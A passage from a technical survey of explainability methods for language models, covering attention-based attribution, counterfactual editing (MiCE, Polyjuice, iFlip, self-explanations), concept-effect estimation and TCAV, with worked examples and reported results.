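The simplest fix is to multiply each attention weight by the length of its value vector. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 then counts for 0.06, less than the 0.4 for a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2. When Jin and colleagues made this change to RIFT, its results stayed about the same on the lookup tasks and got slightly worse on SQuAD.

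ALTI-Logit goes further and divides up the logit of the chosen output token, so its scores do relate to a particular answer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the method treats the attention weights as constants and follows the value vectors back through the layers. It does not trace the contributions of feed-forward layers back to the input.

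Gradients can also connect the scores to an answer. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) weighted the attention in each head by its relevance to the chosen class and by the gradient of that class's score. They then removed the negative values and combined the layers. A later version used only attention and gradients. Both versions can distinguish the answer "positive" from the answer "negative", but removing negative values hides evidence against the chosen answer.

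AttnLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the logit of the chosen answer backwards through the model, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions. In attention, the model multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text, so the method needs a rule for dividing the credit between them. AttnLRP splits it equally. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and gives all the credit to the value vectors. AttnLRP needs about as much compute as one backward pass.

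Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves. They did this for Llama 2 7B on film reviews and on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. For Mixtral 8x7B, they measured how often the top-ranked token was part of the answer people marked in SQuAD, which tests plausibility.

| Method | Film reviews, area | Wikipedia, area | SQuAD, top token in answer |
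|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% |
| Rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

Rollout's negative areas mean that removing its lowest-ranked tokens did more damage than removing its highest-ranked ones, even though Achtibat and colleagues had tuned its settings on part of the data. Adding gradients brought most of the improvement over plain rollout, so AttnLRP leads the gradient version by much less.

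*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how a programmer writes the calculation. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule of equal halves gives 2, 3 and 4 scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24.

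You and colleagues also measured how closely each method matched leave-one-out scores for BERT. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.08 for rollout, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. On full IMDb reviews, it was 0.04, 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. Their formula for rollout omits the residual connection, so the rollout figures may describe a cruder version. None of these methods is a good substitute for leave-one-out on long texts. *Revisiting LRP* adds that earlier LRP methods for these models ignore the encoding of token positions, so the credit they assign no longer sums to the model's output.

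### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging over heads treats them all alike, although some copy relevant facts and others attend to seemingly unrelated text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, which learns how much each head's attention says about influence. The score of a source $i$, such as a sentence, is

$$A_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

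where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. Unlike rollout, AT2 does not multiply attention across layers.

To learn the coefficients $\theta$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to 32 random sets of tokens in each of 2,000 examples, then fitted the coefficients to predict the effect on the response. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. ContextCite, with 32 removals per response, would use the same number of runs to explain about 2,000 responses. Once the coefficients are learned, each new explanation takes less than half the time of one run of the model, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

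In tests with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each response using many removals. It always beat gradients and the plain average of attention weights, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Results were similar whether its training examples came from the task itself or from a general collection of instructions. AT2 also worked on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where it scored the parts of the written reasoning that led to the final answer.

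The comparison with gradients and plain attention is biased towards AT2, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the effect of removing text as the correct answer both to train AT2 and to test the methods. They also used AT2 to select passages on HotpotQA, keeping only those it scored highest and having the model answer again. The new answers were better than those based on all the passages, and better than those based on passages chosen by plain attention or by a surrogate fitted to 32 removals. AT2 was therefore good at finding relevant passages, though these need not be the ones that produced the original answer.

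## Counterfactuals: finding an edit that changes the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would make the model answer differently. Attribution scores, by contrast, show only how much each part of a text mattered. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model gave one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have given another if those variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that changes the result.

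### The search for the closest edit

Wachter and colleagues turn this definition into a search for the edited input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the model's output, $y'$ is the output the user wants instead, and $d$ is a distance. The first term penalises edits that miss the desired output, and the second penalises large edits. In practice, the search starts with a low $\lambda$ and raises it until the output is close enough to $y'$.

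Suppose the user wants a probability of 0 for "not bad film" and measures distance by the number of deleted words. Leaving the phrase unchanged gives a loss of $0.64\lambda$, and deleting "not" gives a loss of $1 + 0.01\lambda$. The unchanged phrase has the lower loss until $\lambda$ reaches about 1.6, after which the search deletes "not".

For tabular data, Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing each feature's absolute change by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. Minimizing this distance tends to leave most features unchanged. They tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. At first the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data coded only as 0 or 1, so they restricted race to those two values.

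With that restriction, the counterfactuals for the two black students in their example changed both race and exam score, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. This is evidence that the predictions for the black students depended on race. The predictions for the white students may also have depended on race, because one counterfactual shows only some of the factors that affect a prediction. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

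### What text requires

Words can't be changed a little at a time, as an exam score can in a numerical search. Methods for text therefore propose whole edits, such as replacing "bad" with "good", and run the model on each.

The edited text must also be something a person might write, such as the review "bad film" rather than "not film". Wachter and colleagues draw this lesson from image classifiers, where changes that people can barely see may flip the label, apparently because the altered image is no longer quite like a real one. A fluent sentence can still be implausible, such as one about a 12-year-old with 20 years of work experience. The usual automatic measures check only fluency, by computing how improbable the text is under another language model.

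Researchers commonly measure how close two texts are by edit distance or semantic similarity. Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, often divided by the length of the original. Semantic similarity compares vectors that represent the meaning of each text. The two measures can give conflicting results. Deleting "not" changes only one word but reverses the meaning, and replacing every word with a synonym barely affects the meaning despite the large edit distance.

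Validity, or the flip rate, is the share of proposed edits that change the model's answer. Minimality is how little the edits change the original text. These goals conflict because the smallest valid edit only just changes the answer. A larger edit is more likely to change it but is less informative. For example, rewriting "not bad film" as "dreadful, tedious rubbish" would probably flip the label without showing what the label had depended on.

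### How "bad" can matter and still score zero

If the model labels a review positive when the probability is above 0.50, deleting either "not" or "bad" from "not bad film" flips the label. The probability falls from 0.80 to 0.10 without "not" and to 0.40 without "bad". Each edit removes only one word, so both are smallest counterfactuals, even though the Shapley value of "bad" is zero.

Both results are correct. The counterfactual measures only the effect of removing "bad" from the phrase as written, where "bad" adds 0.40. The Shapley value averages that effect with the opposite effect "bad" has when "not" is absent. Someone who wants to know whether this review would keep its label without "bad" needs the counterfactual.

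Counterfactuals discard information too. Both deletions count equally as flips, although one changes the probability much more. With a threshold of 0.35, deleting "bad" would not flip the label.

### MiCE: using gradients to choose where to edit

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used attributions to guide the search. MiCE works as follows:

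1. Mask the tokens with the largest gradients in each training text, and fine-tune T5, a language model that can fill gaps, to restore them when given the text's label.
2. To explain a new prediction, mask its highest-ranked tokens, give T5 the label that the user wants instead, and sample 15 ways of filling the gaps.
3. Run the explained model on the results. Use a binary search over the share of masked tokens, up to 55%, to find a small edit that flips the label.
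4. If no edit works, continue from the three most promising ones, for at most three rounds.

Ross and colleagues used MiCE to explain RoBERTa classifiers. It flipped every prediction on IMDb film reviews (with edits averaging 17% of the text's length), 99% on newsgroup topics (26%) and 92% on multiple-choice reading questions (33%). Masking random tokens, instead of using gradients to choose them, raised the average edit on IMDb to 26%, so the gradients helped to find smaller edits.

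Changing 17% of a 200-word review still means changing about 35 words. People make edits of similar size for the same purpose, but so many changes leave the reader unsure which ones mattered. A user can find out by undoing them one at a time and keeping only those needed to flip the answer. MiCE also requires gradients, and each IMDb edit took about 15 seconds.

### Polyjuice: a general-purpose editor

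*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to produce many kinds of edit. The user can request a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and mark where it should go. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that these edits are generated without using the model being explained. To turn them into an explanation, someone must run that model on them and select the ones that change its prediction. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice needs existing counterfactual pairs to learn from, which many tasks lack.

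Polyjuice can reveal behaviour that attributions miss. In one example, a classifier was 98.2% confident that two questions about helping a friend with depression were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" a low score, but replacing it with "woman" in one question flipped the answer. "In depression" had a high score, but replacing "depression" with "suicidal" did not change the answer. The software computed the scores by masking words, and masking "friend" can have a different effect from replacing it.

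Wu and colleagues then showed SHAP explanations to 13 graduate students and let them try their own edits. The students still mispredicted the classifier's answer for 45% of the Polyjuice edits chosen to contradict the SHAP scores, little better than guessing. Because these edits were chosen to be surprising, the result doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people in general.

### iFlip: checking each edit and trying again

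Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, use a prompted language model as the editor, so there is no need to train one. Their method, iFlip, runs in a loop:

1. The editor receives the text, its current label and the desired label, and writes an edited version.
2. The explained model classifies the new version. If it gives the desired label, the loop stops.
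3. Otherwise, the editor receives its failed attempt with some feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The feedback can be the explained model's confidence, a list of influential words from a method such as SHAP or LIME, or the editor's own critique. The study used large language models only as editors, and the models it explained were BERT and RoBERTa classifiers.

The table gives results for BERT with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor. FIZLE prompts for an edit once, CGG adds a list of influential words to the prompt, and Causal What-Ifs revises its edits without outside feedback. For SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the editor changed only the second sentence. Each cell shows the flip rate, then the semantic similarity to the original.

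| Method | IMDb reviews | AG News topics | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.42 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.93 |
| CGG | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.94 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.42 / 0.90 |
| iFlip, written critique | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.86 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.46 | 0.60 / 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues report that iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% on average, in relative terms, and lowered similarity by only 4.95%. Similarity fell more on news articles, from about 0.70 for the two single-attempt methods to around 0.50 for iFlip.

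Most of the gain seems to come from checking the edits and retrying. With the smaller OLMo2-7B as editor, repeated attempts without feedback flipped 74% of the news labels, compared with 31% for FIZLE and 51% for CGG. Giving the editor the words that SHAP ranked highest raised this to 80%, but random words raised it to 79%. When the editor changed the first sentence of each SNLI pair, random words worked better than any of the four attribution methods. Attributions may have helped MiCE more because its editor could rewrite only the masked words, whereas iFlip's editors often rephrased whole sentences.

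Stopping at the first success also helped, since further revision sometimes undid a valid edit. But the first successful edit may not be the smallest, so it is worth saving that edit and then trying to undo parts of it. When the feedback is written critiques, the loop needs only the label from the model being explained, so it also works for closed models.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

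The approach that takes the least computation is to ask a language model how the input would have to differ for its answer to change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether the edits that models suggest do change the answer and are as small as possible. They used three small tables with two to four features each, covering income, house prices and heart disease, because nobody can be certain of finding the smallest such edit in ordinary text.

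Each table had between 1,600 and 1,936 rows, one for every combination of the allowed values. Mayne and colleagues turned each row into a sentence and had the model classify it, which showed exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model for a counterfactual to each prediction and ran the edited input in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer could not influence the result. Excess distance is how much further a valid edit went than the smallest edit that would have worked, on a scale where 1 is the full span of the table.

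The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When the prompt didn't ask for a small edit, nearly all the replies were valid, but few were minimal. The replies from o3 were all valid on all three tables. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

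When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income table fell from 97% to 36%. For o3, validity fell to around 40%, although its valid edits were now close to minimal:

| Table | Excess distance, any edit | Smallest edit found, any edit | Excess distance, minimal edit requested | Smallest edit found, minimal edit requested |
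|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4.3% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. They ruled out unstable predictions, at least for Llama 3.3 on the income table, where 91.4% of the invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the whole problem either, since o3 and the DeepSeek models could compare distances almost perfectly. None of 30 reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 70B included an attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited input, and many read as if some other model would make the decision. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

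Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, for minimal edits to film reviews and to sentence pairs from e-SNLI. The flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the edits stayed close to the original text. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

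The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original but didn't compare them with the smallest edits that would have worked, and they say their results don't show that the edits were minimal. Film reviews are also easier to edit, because a model can often flip the label by swapping a few emotional words, whereas in the table tasks it has to identify the age or floor area at which its answer changes.

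Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the model name the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and more plausible, in that they overlapped more with the words people had marked, but they were less faithful because they flipped the model's answer less often.

Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. With any model, a user can check validity by running the proposed edit in a new conversation, but finding out whether a smaller edit would have worked requires searching through other edits.

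### Which model should decide whether the label flipped

Some studies have the editor, or a separate judge model, classify the edited texts. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of judge affects the flip rate. The study compared 15 judge models with 90 people, who labelled samples of the same edits. For news articles edited by Qwen2.5-7B with FIZLE, the flip rate was 31% to 62% according to seven judges and 80% according to people. For film reviews edited the same way, it was 84% to 88% according to the judges and 62% according to people. People labelled only 45 edits in each case, but sampling error can't explain gaps this large. The judges whose labels matched people's most often came from a different model family than the editor and weren't fine-tuned on the task.

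The study concerns edits for use as training data, which must change the true label. An edit that explains a model must change that model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. If a classifier still labels the edited sentence "It is great for no one" positive, the edit has flipped the true label and is useful for training, but it is not a counterfactual for that classifier. A flip rate therefore measures validity in the sense used here only if the labels come from the model being explained.

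### Estimating a concept's effect from edits

Edits can also measure how much a concept, such as gender or work experience, affects a model's output. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, describe the two usual quantities. If an edit changes a concept from $c$ to $c'$, its effect on one text is

$$\text{ICaCE}(x) = f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x),$$

and its average effect over a set of texts $D$ is

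$$\text{CaCE} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \bigl[f(x_{\to c'}) - f(x_{\to c})\bigr].$$

The average compares two versions of every text, one with the concept set to $c'$ and one with it set to $c$. Comparing reviews that complain about the service with reviews that don't would be misleading, because restaurants with bad service may also have bad food. Food quality is then a confounder, a factor linked to both the concept and the model's output.

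Editing a concept also requires deciding whether to change the things it affects. Giving a job applicant a university degree, for example, would normally change their work history too. Leaving the work history alone shows the direct effect of the degree, while changing both shows the total effect. Toker and colleagues built data sets with an explicit causal graph, which specifies how concepts influence one another. They changed one concept, updated everything that depends on it, and had a language model rewrite the text with all other settings fixed.

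This makes the effects exact for their synthetic texts. CEBaB, an earlier benchmark, had people edit short restaurant reviews, which only approximates the effects. Toker and colleagues compared explanation methods with the exact effects. Matching, which finds an existing text that has the new concept value and is otherwise similar, performed best overall but still left substantial room for improvement.

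Outside such benchmarks, an edit nearly always changes more than the concept. Swapping "he" for "she" also changes the wording, and language models can react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer to 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

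Their remedy is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens. If $p$ is the original prompt, $p'$ the version with the concept changed and $p''$ the paraphrase, the quantity to test is

$$\Delta = d(p, p') - d(p, p''),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts. Matching the size of the edit matters because larger paraphrases flip more answers. On one medical question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens went from 5% to 60%.

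Yang and colleagues applied this test to an earlier study that had found two Llama models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, all for exaggerated, emotional language on the smaller model. Rerunning the same prompt is not a sufficient control, because 12 of 14 effects that exceeded the model's random variation disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

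The test can still detect real effects. In short biographies, changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. The same swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, so a study that counted only flips could easily have dismissed the bias. Users of closed models that return no probabilities can do little except count flips, so they need many more examples to find an effect of this size.

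A non-significant result doesn't prove that the concept has no effect. The medical data sets were small, and a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, which makes the comparison stricter than intended.

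## TCAV: testing the influence of a concept

TCAV looks for a concept in the model's activations and, unlike counterfactual editing, leaves the text unchanged. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to answer questions such as whether stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra.

### The procedure

1. Collect examples of the concept and a set of random examples. Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30 images per concept.
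2. Choose a layer and record its activations for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length one. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), $v$.
5. For each input of the class in question, compute how fast the class's logit would rise if the activations moved along $v$. This rate is the directional derivative.
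6. Report the share of inputs for which it is positive.
7. Repeat with new random sets, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

If $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for input $x$, and $h$ turns those activations into the logit, the derivative is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v ,$$

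and the score for a set of inputs $X$ is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|} .$$

The repetitions are necessary because any two sets of examples produce a CAV, even two sets of random images. But even a small effect can pass the t-test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is clearly significantly different from 0.5. The runs also reuse the same concept examples, so repeating them cannot detect badly chosen examples.

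Scores for CAVs trained to separate two random sets provide a useful baseline. When all the inputs have similar gradients, almost any direction scores close to 0 or 1, so a score of 0.95 is meaningful only if random CAVs seldom reach it.

To make finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues train the classifier on two concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, instead of one concept and random examples. They call the result a relative CAV.

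### A case in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer has only two activations and the concept is negation. Texts with a negation average (3, 4), random texts average (0, 0), and the classifier's boundary is perpendicular to the line between them. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The model labels four reviews positive, and the first is "not bad film":

| Review | Gradient of the "positive" logit | Derivative along the CAV |
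|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.20 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 |
| 4 | (−5, 0) | −3.00 |

Two of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which normally means the concept has no consistent effect. But the average derivative is about −0.72. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacking concept-based explanations, calls this average the magnitude TCAV score. The ordinary score gives the fall of 3.00 the same weight as the fall of 0.20, and would also treat a derivative of zero as negative.

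The average can also mislead, since without the fourth review it would be +0.05. It is safest to look at all the derivatives, but they describe only the effect of a tiny step towards the concept. A review without any negation can have a positive derivative, which means that a little more of the concept would raise the logit, not that negation produced the label.

### What changes for language models

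An image network has the same number of activations for every picture, but a language model has a separate vector for each token, so TCAV users have to choose which vectors to read. With encoders, they usually choose the marker token at the start, whose vector feeds the classifier. With decoders, they usually choose the last token, since it is the only one that can draw on the whole text.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that the last token can be a poor place to look for a concept. Using linear classifiers on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, they tested how well different tokens revealed whether a text contained a concept. These are F1 scores on three text data sets:

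| Tokens used | PERSUADE | El Capitan | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random token | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Most strongly activated tokens | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

In this experiment, the last token was no better than a random one for detecting the concept, but TCAV measures influence on the output. The model produces its answer from the last position, and a prompt that ends by asking for the label may lead the model to gather the relevant information there. Before computing derivatives, the user should check that the classifier can recognise the concept in new texts at the chosen position.

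**Output.** A decoder has logits only for tokens, not for classes. As with attributions, TCAV can instead use the difference between two labels' logits or, for a longer answer, the average log probability of its tokens. The last layer is a bad choice for this test because the calculation from there to the logits is almost linear. The gradient therefore hardly varies between inputs, and the score will be close to 0 or 1 for almost any direction.

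**Contrasting texts.** Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, had GPT-4o write sentences containing a concept and contrasted them with random sentences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This is convenient, but a classifier could separate the two sets by recognising GPT-4o's style. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, used about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for toxic and for harmless text. In one version, they also checked whether each response contained or lacked the concept as intended, and dropped the prompts that failed.

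Changing the contrast set can reverse a conclusion. If the comparison texts in the two-dimensional case averaged (6, 0) instead of (0, 0), the difference from the negation texts would be (−3, 4) and the CAV would be (−0.6, 0.8). The four derivatives would become −1.00, 1.00, 0.02 and 3.00. The TCAV score would rise to 0.75 and the average derivative to about +0.76, even though the model, reviews and negation texts stayed the same.

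### Why repeated runs disagree

A concept might score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next because each run draws different random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that, with the concept examples held fixed, the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, tables, text and combined data supported this result.

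The TCAV score can keep varying between runs even as the CAV stabilizes. If an input's true derivative is zero, a tiny error in the CAV makes the estimate positive or negative, and the input then counts fully or not at all. More random examples shrink the error, but the estimate is still as likely to be positive as negative. Each run uses a single CAV for all inputs, so inputs with similar gradients change sign together, and testing more of them may not reduce the variance. Averaging the score over $s$ independent runs reduces its variance as $1/s$.

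None of this covers the choice of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept from different data sets pointed in quite different directions.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the all-or-nothing vote with a graded one. They estimate the standard deviation $\tau_i$ of each input's derivative from the variability of the CAV, and compute

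$$\text{TCAV}_\kappa = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\, \frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. They propose two settings for $\kappa$:

- With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation either way.
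- With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the expected score is the same as when averaging $s$ runs, but the variance is about a third lower.

Either way, the user trains one CAV on all the examples. The usual practice of splitting a fixed number of examples among several runs makes each CAV noisier.

Graded votes do not solve the problem of the fourth review. Suppose each of the CAV's two numbers has an independent standard deviation of 0.2. With $\kappa = 1$, the four votes are 0.81, 0.19, 1.00 and 0.00, and the score is again 0.50. Dividing by $\tau_i$ cancels the length of the gradient, so a derivative of 0.14 can count as a full vote and one of −3.00 only as zero. The method measures how certain the sign is, so the size of the effect must still be reported separately. The score's variance is lower but not negligible, because at $\kappa = 1$ the vote of an input with no true sensitivity is equally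 likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The experiments used photographs of birds, so the method's performance on text is still an open question.

### Manipulating the concept vector

Someone can also choose a CAV to push TCAV towards the result they want. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, note that the vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary set of non-concept examples. In their attack, they chose a target sign for each class's derivatives, then optimised the CAV so that as many derivatives as possible had that sign. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, this shifted the derivatives for three classes and pushed the TCAV scores towards 0 or 1.

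The attack changes the vector directly, so it is a worst case. It doesn't show that a dishonest auditor could get the same vector by selecting plausible examples, although the two-dimensional case suggests that selection alone can change the vector considerably. An auditor can guard against this by publishing both sets of examples and repeating the test with a contrast set chosen by someone else.

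### Applications to text

An early use on text concerned abusive language. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, asked why RoBERTa classifiers trained before the pandemic missed much of the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They found that CAVs from trained linear classifiers depended so much on the random examples that the results weren't reproducible. They therefore averaged the activations of five concept examples at a time, and did this 1,000 times per concept. The table gives average scores for the "abusive" class:

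| Concept | Trained on Wikipedia comments | Trained on general Twitter abuse | Trained on tweets about East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmless tweets about COVID-19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Explicit anti-Asian abuse | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Implicit anti-Asian abuse | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| General hate | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The scores match the classifiers' mistakes. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments had an F1 score of 0.69 on a mostly explicit set of tweets and 0.27 on a mostly implicit one. Nejadgholi and colleagues used a version of the score for single texts to find the 3,000 least explicit examples in a new training set. Adding them raised the F1 score on the implicit set to 0.61, while adding examples on which the classifier had low confidence raised it only to 0.54. This improvement is better evidence for the method than the scores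 themselves.

Random tweets score 0.00 here, although a meaningless direction should score about 0.5 on average in the original procedure. This is probably because these CAVs are plain averages with no contrast set subtracted, and the average of ordinary tweets points away from "abusive". A score of zero therefore means that a concept behaves like ordinary tweets, not that the classifier ignores it.

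*Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) used TCAV to examine how a toxicity classifier uses positive and negative sentiment, and *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023) used it to look for false causal links in abuse classifiers.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, combine TCAV with attention. They compute a derivative at every token, multiply it by the attention $a_i$ that the classification token pays to token $i$, and average over the $n$ tokens:

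$$S_{\text{attn}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \bigl[\nabla h(f(x))\bigr]_i \cdot v .$$

The score is again the share of inputs with a positive result. Despite its title, the paper tests this part of the work only on an image model, where the concept closest in meaning to the class usually dominated in the deeper layers. The scores differed from those of ordinary TCAV, but without a known right answer, the test could not show which was better. The weighting is also hard to justify, because the gradient at a token already reflects how later attention uses that token.

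BiasLens, the method of Gao and colleagues, measures bias in decoders without a test set. To see whether a model links "doctor" more closely to "male" than to "female", it trains a CAV for each concept on last-token activations. It then pushes the activations along the CAV at every layer until the classifier is 99.9% sure that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, converts the final activations before and after the push, and the difference represents the concept. The bias score is

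$$\bigl|\cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{male}}) - \cos(C_{\text{doctor}}, C_{\text{female}})\bigr| .$$

Gao and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.85 between BiasLens and established bias measures, but only 4 of the 18 correlations in their main comparison are that high. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations range from −0.94 to 1.00, depending on the measure. The 12 correlations with measures of the models' behaviour are all consistent with ranking only six items, and with so few items large correlations arise easily by chance. BiasLens also leaves out TCAV's derivative, so it can show that two concepts have similar representations but not that the similarity affects what the model writes about doctors.

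### Concepts a model encodes and concepts it uses

A classifier that finds a concept in the activations shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. The classifier may also have memorised particular words instead of finding the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this called a control task, which gives each word an arbitrary label. If the classifier learns the arbitrary labels just as well, its accuracy on the concept is little evidence that it found the concept.

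Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what Gemma-2-9B-Instruct encodes and what it uses. They instructed the model to answer wrongly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features, which they ranked once by how closely they matched the direction of a linear truth classifier and once by how strongly the gradient tied them to the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

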